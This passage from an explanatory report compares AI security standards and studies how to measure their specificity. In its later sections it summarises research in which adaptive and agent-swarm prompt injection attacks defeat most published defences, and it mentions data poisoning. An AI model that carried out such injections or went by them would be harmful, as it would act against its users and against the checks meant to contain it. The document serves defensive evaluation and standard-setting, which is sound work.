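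The MCP guide would help more with finding out what happened. TechInformed's *CIS extends security controls to AI agents and MCP access* says the guide focuses on secure tool access, software identities and auditable interactions. With good records, the shop could trace the tool calls that followed the attacker's email and work out which customers to warn.

### Numerical pass marks in China

China's requirements for generative AI include numbers, though mainly for a different purpose. In February 2024, its national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published TC260-003, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The figures below are from the 2024 text.

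| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Result needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data, inspected by people | 4,000 items chosen at random | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, inspected with keywords or classifiers | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 test questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 test questions | Refuses at least 95% |
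| Questions the model should answer | 300 test questions | Refuses at most 5% |

A provider also can't collect data from a source if more than 5 percent of a sample is illegal or harmful. These requirements specify how strong a control must be and what proof is needed better than anything in AISVS or the CSA matrix. For example, a model fails if it refuses only 280 of the 300 questions it should refuse, because the minimum is 285. Because the last two rows set opposing requirements, a provider can't pass with a model that refuses everything.

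However, "acceptable" here mostly refers to content. TC260's 31 risks include content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination and infringements of other people's rights. People still have to judge whether a given answer falls under one of them. For attacks on the system itself, TC260 tells providers to separate the training and inference environments and to monitor inputs for injection attacks, but it sets no pass mark for either. The shop's assistant could therefore meet every threshold in the table and still send $900 to the attacker.

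The sampling method wouldn't transfer easily to security either. If an attacker had poisoned 250 of the ten million pages scraped by the company in the previous section, a random sample of 4,000 would contain 0.1 poisoned pages on average, so the inspectors would most likely see none. Even if they found one, the data would still be more than 96 percent acceptable.

A 90 percent pass mark would also be a poor one for prompt injection because attackers, unlike most ordinary users, try to get a bad answer and can keep trying. If the assistant had a 90 percent chance of resisting each malicious email, independently of the others, an attacker who sent ten would have a 65 percent chance of getting at least one through. The shop would need a number that accounts for repeated attempts, or one that applies to the damage a single successful attempt can do.

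### Authors, certificates and revisions

The three Western documents, from OWASP, CSA and CIS, all address the shop's problem by putting limits around the agent, mainly through permissions, isolation and records, rather than relying only on the model's judgement. All three are voluntary unless a customer or regulator requires them. Government agencies are also beginning to offer practical advice on agents. According to National Law Review, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices in October 2026 for preparing for, containing and reporting incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents.

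Practitioners wrote much of this material, and some of them sell related products. According to *Securing LLMs, AI Agents, and MCP* (Sander, 2026), Astrix is the principal author of the CIS guides on language models and agents. Astrix's business is securing the identities that software uses to log in. Beard's account of AISVS comes from LRQA, which sells security testing. Practitioners are well placed to write requirements that others can carry out, but those who sell products may give more weight to the problems their products solve. The shop should therefore compare the guides' priorities with its own risks before it buys anything.

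The documents differ more on certification. CSA's STAR for AI scheme lets a company publish a self-assessment of 320 questions (Level 1) or get certified by an outside auditor (Level 2). OWASP doesn't certify products against the web standard it modelled AISVS on, and it presents AISVS as a tool for design, testing, audits and procurement. If a supplier claims to meet "AISVS Level 2", the shop should ask who tested it and see the results. CIS presents its guides as help for enterprises that already use its controls. In China, providers of public generative AI services that must register with the authorities submit an assessment against each requirement, so a regulator sees the results.

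AIUC-1, a separate certificate for AI agents, covers security, safety and reliability. Bregkou finds that 104 of CSA's 247 controls have no counterpart in the AIUC-1 version for the second quarter of 2026. Of these, 97 cover general matters such as physical security and staffing, which AIUC-1 deliberately leaves to other certificates. A customer who saw only the AIUC-1 certificate would still need to ask how the servers are physically protected.

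All of these texts are changing quickly. CSA updated its matrix within a year, and OWASP had begun work on AISVS 1.01 while 1.0 was still its latest stable version. SANS, a security training organisation, describes a group called MOSAIC that is working to keep the documents aligned. As part of that work, OWASP's AI Exchange project has introduced a shared taxonomy linking terms and controls across standards. Frequent revision makes sense while attacks change so fast, but it causes trouble in contracts. OWASP warns that its requirement numbers may change between versions and recommends including the version in citations, as in "v1.0-C9.4.3". If the shop's contract cites only "C9.4.3", OWASP takes that to mean the latest text, so the supplier's obligation could change after both sides have signed.

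## How are frameworks compared on specificity and usefulness?

A consistent comparison of these documents would help a company choose one its engineers could act on. Researchers and security teams use four main methods. They map which threats or components a document covers, count features of its wording, audit it line by line for instructions that would leave a system insecure, or ask the people who have to follow it. The results can conflict, because a document may cover every component and still give engineers very little to implement.

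### Mapping coverage

The AI Defense Matrix is a simple coverage map by security specialists Sounil Yu and Lenny Zeltser. Its eight rows are things a company may need to defend, including AI models, training data and the identities of AI agents. Its six columns are the functions in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. In *Making Sense of Security for AI*, Zeltser suggests checking whether the company has any process or technology in each of the 48 cells. The empty cells become a list of gaps.

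This is a quick way to find gaps. A company with strict controls on its model weights might find it has no way to detect a stolen agent credential. But the matrix can't show whether the controls in a cell are any good. "Protect the model appropriately" would fill the cell for protecting AI models just as well as a detailed rule with a quarterly test.

MITRE's SAFE-AI gives more help with choosing controls. The *SAFEAI Full Report* offers guidance on securing AI to US agencies, which generally select their controls from NIST's catalogue. According to Rubinlake's *MITRE ATLAS Assess*, SAFE-AI maps the attacks in ATLAS to four elements of an AI system and combines this mapping with the catalogue, so a team can start from an attack and find numbered controls. Because these are NIST's controls, a team that selects AC-6(7) still has to decide how often to review people's access.

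Some maps include percentages. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* estimates how well NIST's catalogue covers each of the 243 controls in an earlier version of the Cloud Security Alliance's matrix, and gives an average of 74.4 percent. Each rating is somebody's judgement, so the average is less precise than the decimal place suggests. Some of the explanations also don't match their controls. AIS-11 is about security boundaries for agents, but the explanation for its rating discusses machine learning pipelines and training infrastructure and doesn't mention agents. The explanation for source code management is about monitoring a running model, and the one for cache protection is about where models come from. The average may still be roughly right, but it would be unwise to prefer one catalogue because it scored 74 and another scored 70.

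It also matters who makes the comparison. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) rates Cisco's own framework alongside others in a table. For content safety, Cisco gives itself a "yes", NIST's attack taxonomy a "partial", and both ATLAS and OWASP a "no". These ratings may be accurate, but ATLAS is a catalogue of attacks, so its "no" mostly shows that MITRE built it for a different purpose.

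Coverage figures go out of date as the list of threats grows. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* reports that ATLAS grew from 66 techniques in October 2025 to 84 after a November update. A framework that covered all 66 could have dropped to 79 percent coverage with no change to its text.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists three questions a security standard must answer: which components need securing, what threats they face, and what counts as adequate protection in each context. Coverage maps deal with components and threats, but teams find adequacy the hardest to work out for themselves.

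### Counting words and blanks

A program can find some signs of specificity in a document's text. Binding verbs are the easiest to find. In the ETSI standard, developers "shall" document where public training data came from but only "should" record the address and date, so counting these verbs would correctly show that the more useful detail is optional. A program can also search for undefined terms such as "appropriate" and "regular", and calculate what share of a document's parameters it fills in.

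These counts can point to real problems. In *Compliance Cautions* (2020), Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues audited three US security standards. In the standard for electricity companies, seven of the 21 problems involved undefined terms such as "when feasible" and "unnecessary". In the one for card payments, ten problems involved technical controls with no timeline. They recommend that every requirement name a responsible person, and that every required action have either a fixed interval or a deadline after a triggering event. An editor could check a draft standard against both recommendations in an afternoon.

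Two people who count the same words should get the same answer, which makes the method good for long documents and for comparing successive versions. But it doesn't measure whether a value is sensible. The earlier rule on access to model weights would get the top score once a manager had filled in its four blanks, even with loose values. Counting binding verbs has a similar weakness, because "shall consider" counts as binding.

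### Auditing line by line

Stevens and colleagues read the standards for meaning, which takes far longer. They chose three documents that many US organisations must follow, none of them about AI. IRS Publication 1075 protects federal tax information, PCI DSS protects payment card data, and NERC CIP 007-6 is part of the security rules for the electricity grid. Six researchers separately read every line of the tax standard and logged anything that could leave a system insecure if an organisation followed the text exactly and did nothing more. They kept a problem only if all six agreed on it. Four of them then audited the grid standard, and three audited the card standard.

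To see how consistent they were, they calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how often people disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

> alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the auditors agreed no more than they would by chance. If they would disagree on 40 passages in 100 by chance but actually disagree on 6, alpha is 0.85. By convention, a value above 0.8 indicates high reliability. Stevens and colleagues got 0.815 for the tax standard, 0.801 for the grid standard and 0.797 for the card standard. This agreement suggests that a similar team would find many of the same problems, but it doesn't prove that the auditors were right, since people with similar training can share a mistake.

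They found 148 problems in total:

| Standard | Controls | Problems | Problems per 100 controls | High or extremely high risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IRS Publication 1075 (tax) | 309 | 81 | 26 | 15 |
| PCI DSS 3.2 (cards) | 851 | 46 | 5 | 8 |
| NERC CIP 007-6 (grid) | 79 | 21 | 27 | 5 |

The grid standard has the fewest problems, and Stevens and colleagues judged it the strongest of the three, but it is also by far the shortest. Per 100 controls, it has the most problems by a narrow margin, and the card standard clearly has the fewest. Neither ranking is very reliable, because one document may use five controls to cover what another covers in one. Such audits are more useful for finding passages to fix than for ranking documents.

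The auditors assigned each problem to one of four root causes:

- **Under-defined process** (76 problems): the text lacks a step or detail that security depends on. The tax standard has agencies list the devices on their network, but not compare the list with the devices that should be there. An attacker's device could end up on the official inventory.
- **Data vulnerability** (45): following the text would itself expose data. After an attack, the tax standard lets technicians restore a backup without checking whether the attacker had already infected it.
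- **Ambiguous specification** (24): readers could reasonably interpret the text in different ways. Agencies must review their access policy after a "significant change", which the tax standard doesn't define. It also doesn't identify the reviewer, so a recruiter with no security training would do.
- **Unenforceable control** (3): nobody could enforce the text as written. The tax standard requires physical protections such as guards and badges, which make little sense for someone working at home.

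Missing or ambiguous detail therefore accounts for 100 of the 148 problems. This is good evidence that vagueness is a common fault even in mandatory standards, but precise instructions can also be bad. The tax standard makes passwords expire after a set period, which encourages people to write them down. Stevens and colleagues think some organisations would have made a better decision with no rule at all. The grid standard is clear that companies must keep event logs for 90 days, but some intruders stay in a network for years before anyone notices them.

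The writers of a standard can also use the results of an audit. The group drafting version 4 of the card standard adopted one recommendation before it opened the draft for comment. By contrast, Stevens and colleagues contacted the IRS nine times over three months and received only automated replies.

### An audit of three AI frameworks

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to NIST's AI RMF, the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), and the AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Five researchers, none of whom wrote the paper, read the documents line by line. Their alphas were 0.88 for the AI RMF, 0.90 for ALTAI and 0.84 for the ICO toolkit. Four experts then reviewed a selection of the concerns, weighted towards the most serious, and kept a concern if at least three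 of them accepted it. They dropped nine concerns for the AI RMF, one for ALTAI and two for the ICO toolkit, but the paper does not report how many they reviewed.

The final list has 136 concerns, with the same four root causes:

| Root cause | AI RMF | ALTAI | ICO toolkit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under-defined process | 32 | 19 | 9 |
| Ambiguous specification | 20 | 5 | 8 |
| Data vulnerability | 16 | 4 | 11 |
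| Unenforceable control | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 78 | 28 | 30 |

Missing or ambiguous detail accounts for 93 of the 136, or 68 percent, almost exactly the share that Stevens and colleagues found. The match is not quite independent evidence, because Madhavan and colleagues borrowed both the categories and the method, and auditors who are looking for vagueness are likely to find it. Neither team had a category for requirements that are too detailed.

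The auditors object that the ICO toolkit suggests but doesn't require that organisations map how data flows through their systems. They also object to the phrase "acceptable limits" in NIST's text, because two developers could set completely different limits and both claim to comply.

None of the three frameworks is a security standard, as Madhavan and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that many organisations use the frameworks as security guides anyway and may feel safer than they are, not that the frameworks fail at their original purpose. This is reasonable to investigate, but it means some of the 136 concerns amount to finding that a document about ethics or privacy isn't about security.

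The paper also links each kind of problem to real incidents, but these are less convincing. Anthem's data breach dates from 2015 and the offensive posts by Microsoft's chatbot Tay from 2016, years before any of the three frameworks existed. They are examples of what can go wrong, but not evidence that a gap in a framework caused it. For the ICO toolkit, the paper cites a flaw in MLflow, a tool for managing machine learning projects, that let attackers write files where they shouldn't. A map of data flows might have helped a company find the exposed server, but it wouldn't have fixed the code.

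### Testing the four indices

To compare the frameworks, Madhavan and colleagues rated each concern's probability from 1 (unlikely) to 5 (frequent) and its severity from 1 (negligible) to 4 (catastrophic), then multiplied the two to get a risk score. Four indices build on these ratings. The results below come from the latest version of *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, revised in July 2025.

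| Index | Formula | AI RMF | ALTAI | ICO toolkit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk Severity Index | Sum of all risk scores ÷ number of concerns | 10.54 | 9.21 | 10.10 |
| Root Cause Vulnerability Score | For each root cause, its risk scores ÷ all risk scores; the published figure is the average | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Attack Vector Potential Index | For each root cause, its share of the concerns × its Root Cause Vulnerability Score; then the sum | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
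| Compliance-Security Gap Percentage | Concerns rated high or extremely high ÷ all concerns × 100 | 69.23 | 75.00 | 80.00 |

The Risk Severity Index is an average, so adding trivial problems improves it. If NIST added 78 harmless mistakes to the AI RMF, each with a risk score of 1, the document would have twice as many problems, but its index would fall from 10.54 to 5.77. Multiplying likelihood by severity also, oddly, gives a frequent but negligible problem a higher score (5) than an unlikely catastrophe (4).

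The published root-cause scores contain no information about security. Each score is the average share of the total risk assigned to a root cause. Because the shares add up to 1, the average is always 1 divided by the number of root causes, which is 0.25 for four and 0.33 for three. ALTAI has three only because the experts threw out its one unenforceable control, and it would otherwise have scored 0.25 like the others. ALTAI's weaknesses are concentrated in under-defined processes, but the evidence for that is the count of 19 out of 28, rather than the 0.33 that the paper treats as a sign of it.

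In the Attack Vector Potential Index, the formula multiplies each root cause's share of the concerns by its share of the risk. If the average concern is about equally risky whatever its cause, those two shares are nearly the same, and the index is close to the sum of their squares. The calculation for NIST is:

> (32/78)² + (20/78)² + (16/78)² + (10/78)² = 0.168 + 0.066 + 0.042 + 0.016 = 0.29

The same sum gives 0.51 for ALTAI and 0.30 for the ICO toolkit, so the counts alone reproduce all three published values. Economists use this sum, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. Here it measures how far a few root causes dominate the list of concerns. Madhavan and colleagues interpret it as exposure to attack, but it can't measure that, because fixing concerns can raise it. If NIST fixed 46 of the 78 concerns in its document and left only the 32 under-defined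 processes, the document would be much better, but its index would rise from 0.29 to 1, the worst possible score.

Most readers will probably remember the gap percentage. The abstract of Madhavan and colleagues' paper states that NIST "fails to address 69.23 percent of identified risks", and *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, Cyber Science Lab's web page about the paper, repeats the claim. The figure is the share of the auditors' concerns that they rated high or extremely high, which the formula counts as "unaddressed". It isn't the share of all risks to AI systems that NIST misses, because risks that NIST handles well don't enter the calculation. A framework with two problems, both serious, would have a gap of 100 percent, and one with 200 problems, half of them serious, would have a gap of 50 percent.

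The figures are also inconsistent. The paper's own counts of high and extremely high concerns give a gap of 62.8 percent for NIST (49 of 78), 60.7 percent for ALTAI (17 of 28) and 63.3 percent for the ICO toolkit (19 of 30), so the frameworks hardly differ. The most likely explanation is that the paper defines "high" in two ways. A concern that is likely and moderately severe counts as high under the written formula but as medium in the appendix's risk matrix. If five of NIST's concerns, four of ALTAI's and five of the ICO toolkit's are of this kind, the two sets of figures agree.

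That wouldn't explain why the discussion section gives NIST's gap as 56.41 percent. The same section reports root-cause scores of 8.50 and 5.79 and an attack index of 4.23, although none of these can exceed 1 under the paper's formulas. One table also swaps the totals for NIST and ALTAI. The first version, from February 2025, is labelled a work in progress, but the July revision still contains the swapped totals and the impossible scores.

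*A Novel Model for Vulnerability Analysis through Enhanced Directed Graphs* (2021) cites earlier research which found that hardly any security metric has a solid theory or good evidence behind it. The indices here don't support a ranking of the frameworks, and the 69 percent figure doesn't measure the share of AI risks that NIST ignores. The list of 136 concerns is still useful to anyone revising these frameworks, since each concern points to a passage they can check.

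### What practitioners notice

Practitioners know things about a standard that its text doesn't reveal, so Stevens and colleagues asked four of them to review 49 of the 148 problems the study had found, prioritizing the most serious. Two worked for New York City's cyber command, one represented a member of the council behind the card standard, and one had helped write the grid rules. The practitioners confirmed 36 of the problems from experience, called ten plausible and rejected three.

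The reviewers confirmed 35 of the 40 problems they saw in the tax and card standards, but only one of nine in the grid standard. The grid expert explained that other documents in the same series deal with many of the weaknesses, and found it hard to judge this standard alone. An AI framework that refers readers elsewhere for conventional security may likewise look worse when audited alone than it would in use.

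But a standard can still be flawed when experts reject an objection to it. The auditors objected that the tax standard leaves the names of a taxpayer's spouse and dependants unprotected. The New York experts disagreed because their city encrypts whole tax records. The standard doesn't require this, so another agency could comply fully and leave the names exposed.

All four had seen auditors use these documents as line-by-line checklists. Before three inspectors examined New York's handling of tax data in early 2018, the city's compliance team spent about four months preparing. The exact wording matters a great deal in such an inspection. The card standard requires companies to correct weaknesses found by penetration testers, who attack a system with its owner's permission, but it sets no deadline, so the weaknesses can stay open to attackers for most of the year. One card assessor said that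 companies often put off the repairs, then assign one or two full-time staff to them for the 30 to 40 days before the next inspection.

Not specifying who is responsible for a task can also be expensive. The grid regulator fined Duke Energy $10 million for 127 violations between 2015 and 2018, and cited confusion over who was responsible for which task as a key problem.

Practitioners can also explain why a weak rule exists. The auditors wanted electricity companies to send their logs to a central store and keep them for much longer than 90 days. The grid expert agreed that 90 days was too short, but pointed out that most of the equipment can't store more than that. Companies also hesitate to add a logging server because attackers could target it and inspectors could fine them over it. Someone who had read only the rule might require three years, which few power stations could meet.

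The reviewers were less certain about risk than about whether a problem existed. For the tax and grid standards, the auditors rated problems as significantly more likely than the practitioners did. For the card standard, the practitioner rated problems as more severe than the auditors did. These disagreements matter for any index that multiplies probability by severity, because changing either rating by one step changes the result.

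A standard's faults may also go unnoticed when experienced organisations use it. In *Above and Beyond*, Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues (2022) studied organisations that provide essential services such as electricity and healthcare, and add their own measures where they think the mandatory rules fall short. A researcher who visited only such organisations could easily credit a vague standard for results that came from its users' skill.

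Four volunteers are too few for firm conclusions, and neither audit involved watching a team put a requirement into practice. Researchers could test a requirement more directly by giving it to several teams, keeping them from conferring, and comparing what they build. If five teams received "Establish security boundaries for agents" and produced five incompatible designs, the wording would have left too much open. Researchers could also record how long each team took and which questions it had to ask. They would still need to attack the finished systems to learn whether any design worked.

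### A scoring sheet

A small team can borrow from all four methods without running a study. The sheet below uses the same six questions as before. For each, the reader writes "settled", "partly" or "open" and gives the reason. In the last row, which comes from the audits, the reader writes the weakest thing an organisation could do and still comply.

One requirement, from the tax standard, is that "every third piece of physical electronic media must be checked" to confirm that staff properly destroyed the tax data on it. The other is C9.4.3 from OWASP's AISVS: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule."

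| Question | Tax standard, section 8.3 | AISVS 1.0, C9.4.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who acts? | Open: no role | Partly: a tester verifies, but nobody has the job of replacing the credentials |
| On which component? | Settled: physical electronic media that held federal tax information | Settled: the credentials that identify agents |
| Doing what? | Partly: check, by any method | Settled: replace them |
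| How strongly? | Settled: one item in three | Open: the old credential might go on working |
| How often? | Partly: at each round of destruction, by implication | Partly: there must be a schedule, with any interval |
| With what proof? | Open: no record, and no definition of "appropriate" destruction | Partly: the tester can compare the schedule with the dates of replacement |
| Weakest thing that complies | Check only the smallest items | Replace credentials every five years |

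The sheet has no total because adding up the answers would mean deciding how many named roles are worth one good test, and the total would hide that decision. The tax standard has more precise wording on strength, because an inspector can count whether "one in three" items were checked. But an agency that destroys ten 8-terabyte drives and twenty 32-gigabyte memory sticks, and lines them up so that every third item is a stick, can comply in full by checking ten sticks, which make up 0.4 percent of the storage. Stevens and colleagues recommend taking storage size into account, which would close this loophole.

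The AISVS requirement needs different changes. A team could set a maximum interval between credential replacements, such as 30 days, name the person who replaces the credentials, and have the tester confirm that logging in with an old one fails. It helps if two people fill in the sheet separately and then compare answers, because the rows they disagree on often contain an ambiguity that neither had noticed.

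## Why do the standards stay general?

OWASP could close the loophole in C9.4.3 by adding "at least every 30 days". A limit on how often prompt injection may succeed would be much harder to write, because nobody knows what rate a well-built system can guarantee. The standards omit both numbers, but for different reasons, and some of those reasons justify general wording much better than others.

### Writing for everyone

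NIST wrote the AI RMF for organisations of every size and sector, and a rule that suits a bank may be impossible for a small firm. For example, version 5 of the rule on model weights requires a second person to approve large transfers, which a company with one engineer can't arrange. This variety is a reason to leave some details open, but not all of them. A ban on shared accounts works for both a bank and a small firm, and CIS sets a single 45-day limit on unused accounts for enterprises in general.

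Standards bodies also need broad agreement, which may keep their standards general. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the AI RMF as consensus-driven. NIST spent 18 months drafting it, with feedback from government, industry and civil society. If six members of a committee replace their credentials every 30 days and four do it once a year, all ten can accept "on a defined schedule", but "every 30 days" would cost the other four money. This explanation is plausible but hard to check from outside, because the finished text doesn't show which numbers the committee rejected. Agreement can also produce a precise but weak number, such as the electricity industry's rule of keeping logs for 90 days, which most of the industry's equipment can already meet.

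A specific test can be out of date by the time a standard is published. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading models had learned to resist fixed, pre-written prompt injections by mid-2025. That autumn, researchers got past them with attacks that adapt to the defence. By autumn 2026, some models resisted more than 99 percent of the attacks carried over from a public competition, but Kurakin and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, then found new attacks that succeeded. If a committee had chosen a set of fixed attacks in mid-2025 and published it as a test 18 months later, leading models would pass easily and a buyer would learn almost nothing from the result.

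Slow publication is a good reason to keep such a test out of the main text. But a standards body could still put the test in a separate document and revise it every few months, as OWASP and the Cloud Security Alliance already do with whole catalogues.

Technology-neutral wording lasts longer. Ee and colleagues describe how Microsoft revised its Security Development Lifecycle, a set of practices for writing secure software. The 2010 version assigned 16 practices to the stages of a project that ran in sequence from design to release. Many developers then moved to short, repeated cycles, and Microsoft later cut the list to 12 practices and stopped tying them to stages. A requirement such as "Test for security flaws before release" would not have needed to change. But neutral wording can still be specific. "Replace every agent's credentials within 30 days" names no product and would still make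 sense if the company changed all its software.

### Who gets the blame

A precise rule also exposes whoever wrote it to criticism and makes violations easier to prove. If a standard requires companies to replace credentials within 30 days and an attacker uses a stolen one on day 20, critics can blame whoever chose the number. If a company takes 31 days, an inspector can prove that it broke the rule. Fear of fines is part of why some electricity companies hesitate to use central logging servers, but how much it affects AI standards is mostly guesswork.

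A precise rule can also protect a company, so a cautious company might want more detail. Elad Schulman runs Lasso Security, which sells AI security products. In SC Media's *Why existing AI security standards fall short*, he complains that after a breach, companies can't say they followed best practice, because no practice is universally accepted. The EU gives providers similar protection by presuming that anyone who follows a cited standard complies with the law.

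Schulman thinks inertia is the main obstacle to a universal standard. That may explain why some of the numbers are missing, but even a motivated committee would have trouble choosing a number for prompt injection.

### Defences that fail when the attacker adapts

A pass mark is useful if systems that pass also tend to resist real attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined whether this was true of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, usually after testing against fixed lists of known attacks or general attack programs not adapted to the defence.

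Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, let the attacker see how each defence responded and try again. More than 90 percent of these adaptive attacks succeeded against most of the 12 defences. Two defences that change how the prompt presents trusted text had let through as few as 1 percent of fixed attacks, but more than 95 percent of adaptive ones succeeded. The figure rose from 2 to 96 percent for MetaSecAlign, a model trained on examples of attacks. PIGuard, a separate model that screens incoming text, did somewhat better, at 71 percent.

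The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 human attackers. On a selection of scenarios and defences, an automated attack succeeded 69 percent of the time, while at least one human attacker succeeded in every case.

These figures don't rank the defences, because the researchers didn't test them all the same way. They also gave the attacker plenty of computing power and didn't try to measure how much effort a successful attack needs. A defence that turned a one-minute attack into a one-week attack could be well worth having, even if it scored badly here. Nasr and colleagues call filters such as PIGuard limited but useful, since they stop some unsophisticated attackers.

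For anyone writing a standard, the most important argument from Nasr and colleagues is that no experiment can prove a defence robust. Testers can only try hard to break it and fail, so a pass depends on how good the attacker was. An engineer testing a bridge doesn't have this problem, because wind doesn't adapt to the bridge's design as an attacker can adapt to a defence.

### What the 2026 results add

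Later work mostly supports these findings, though some of its numbers are smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the most successful fixed and adaptive attacks on a range of defences. On one small model, the average success rate rose from 21.7 percent with fixed attacks to 41.8 percent with adaptive ones. *PIArena* (2026), which describes a shared platform for such tests, reports that defences that work on one benchmark often fail on others. If a standard required only "a recognised benchmark", a supplier could choose one that its product passes.

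The results of a large public competition look more reassuring, though they measure single attempts and a real attacker can keep trying. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and about 3 percent of the attempts succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.5 percent for the most resistant model to 8.5 percent for the least.

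A committee can't simply calculate the risk of many attempts from the risk of one. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for its model Claude Opus 4.5 working as a coding agent. Attackers succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63.0 percent with a hundred. If each attempt independently had a 4.7 percent chance of success, the rates for ten and a hundred attempts would be about 38 and 99 percent. A standard would have to specify how many attempts the tester makes, and that number could determine whether the result looks good or bad.

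Kurakin and colleagues show how much the choice of attacker matters. They built 100 scenarios in which an AI assistant has a task, such as booking a tutoring session, and hidden text is meant to make it do something unrelated, such as recording someone's blood pressure. The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents that shared notes and made up to 320 attempts per scenario. The most resistant model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted the first 150 attempts in 87 scenarios and all 320 in 66. Three models whose weights anyone can download held out in one scenario.

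The results for an older model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, would be awkward for a committee that wanted a pass mark:

| Model running the attack | Attempts allowed | Scenarios in which Gemini 3.8 Flash held out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 150 | 76% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 150 | 73% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 150 | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 320 | 10% |

If the pass mark were 70 percent, Gemini 3.8 Flash would pass when a Flash model attacked it but fail badly when Argon did. A standard could make the results consistent by naming the attacking model, but only until somebody released a better attacker. Argon itself would have got a perfect score with any of the Flash models as the attacker.

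Real products may do better than these numbers. Kurakin and colleagues turned off Google's protections outside the Gemini models, and they used harmless goals, so a model may have complied even if it would have refused to steal data. Even so, they conclude that developers probably shouldn't rely on model training alone.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has a similar view. In a post from 8 December (Computer Weekly, *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*), the NCSC compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form. Programmers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which fix the command before adding the user's text, so the database can only treat that text as data. A language model doesn't separate commands from data in this way, so the NCSC thinks prompt injection may never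 have a complete fix. In the same month, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025).

All this is a good reason to leave out a pass mark for how well a model resists prompt injection, but not to leave out everything else about the test. A standard could still require testers who know how the defence works, as Nasr and colleagues recommend for human testing, and set a minimum number of attempts. It could also require the supplier to publish the success rate and repeat the test after each major update. The buyer would have to decide what rate to accept, but would know how it was measured.

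### Limits outside the model

A standard can also set limits that hold after the model has been fooled, like the shop's $40 cap on refunds. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of nine set-ups, most of which failed. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. Only a filter in ordinary application code held. It checked each reply before the user saw it and let no secrets out in 15,000 attacks.

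Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a program that checks an agent's tool calls against a set of rules. On a small model, it cut the average success rate of attacks from 25.8 percent to 4.2 percent. An attack they designed to get around Progent had a success rate of 2.6 percent. They warn that this is a single small test and that their attack may have been weak. Their company also builds security tools on the same principle.

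With Progent running, the agent completed 27.1 percent of its tasks under attack, down from 45.2 percent, and needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model. A committee might reasonably hesitate to require this kind of protection for everybody. It could still require some fixed limit outside the model and let each organisation choose which actions to restrict.

### Controls that are ready to specify

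Other needs don't depend on an unsolved research problem. The table lists four of them, each with a rule that a standard could state today and a result that would count as failure. In the table, egress means traffic that leaves a network, and a digital signature is a code, made with a secret key, that lets software detect any later change to a file.

| Need | Possible rule | Failing result | What it doesn't stop |
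| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credentials | An agent's credentials expire after a set number of days | An expired credential still works | Use of a stolen credential before it expires |
| Network egress | Servers that hold weights can connect only to listed addresses | A connection to any other address succeeds | Theft through a service on the list |
| Model files | The inference service loads only files with a valid signature | An altered file loads | Poisoning that happened before anyone signed the file |
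| Logging | Every tool call leaves a record that the agent can't edit | A test call is missing from the log | The harmful call itself |

Each control does one narrow job, as the last column shows, but an assessor can check it in an afternoon and get a clear answer. When software compares a date or a signature, a more persuasive prompt doesn't change the result. An attacker would need a bug, a mistake in the settings or a stolen key, and security teams already know how to look for those.

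So no research problem explains why AISVS leaves the credential rotation interval open, or why ETSI requires hashes for shared model components but not for training data. Nobody can prove that 30 days is better than 45, but a committee can set a maximum, let organisations choose any shorter interval, and ask for a written reason when they can't meet it. The exact maximum is a little arbitrary, but it would rule out replacing credentials only every five years.

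### The case for more detail

Security specialists were arguing long before language models about whether rules should be prescriptive (dictating the method) or outcome-based (specifying only the result). The better choice depends largely on whether the person writing the rule or the person following it knows more about the system, and on whether anyone competent will check the work.

Ee and colleagues recommend that companies building the most capable models start from the AI RMF, but they say its generality can make gaps hard to identify. Suppose such a company runs a thorough security evaluation of its public chatbot and reports that it has met MEASURE 2.7, the framework's outcome on evaluating security and resilience, but nobody has checked the server that holds backup copies of the weights. The outcome doesn't mention backups, so nothing in it would alert the company to the gap. If the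 company were using a list of controls with an entry for backups, someone would have to mark that entry "done" or "not done".

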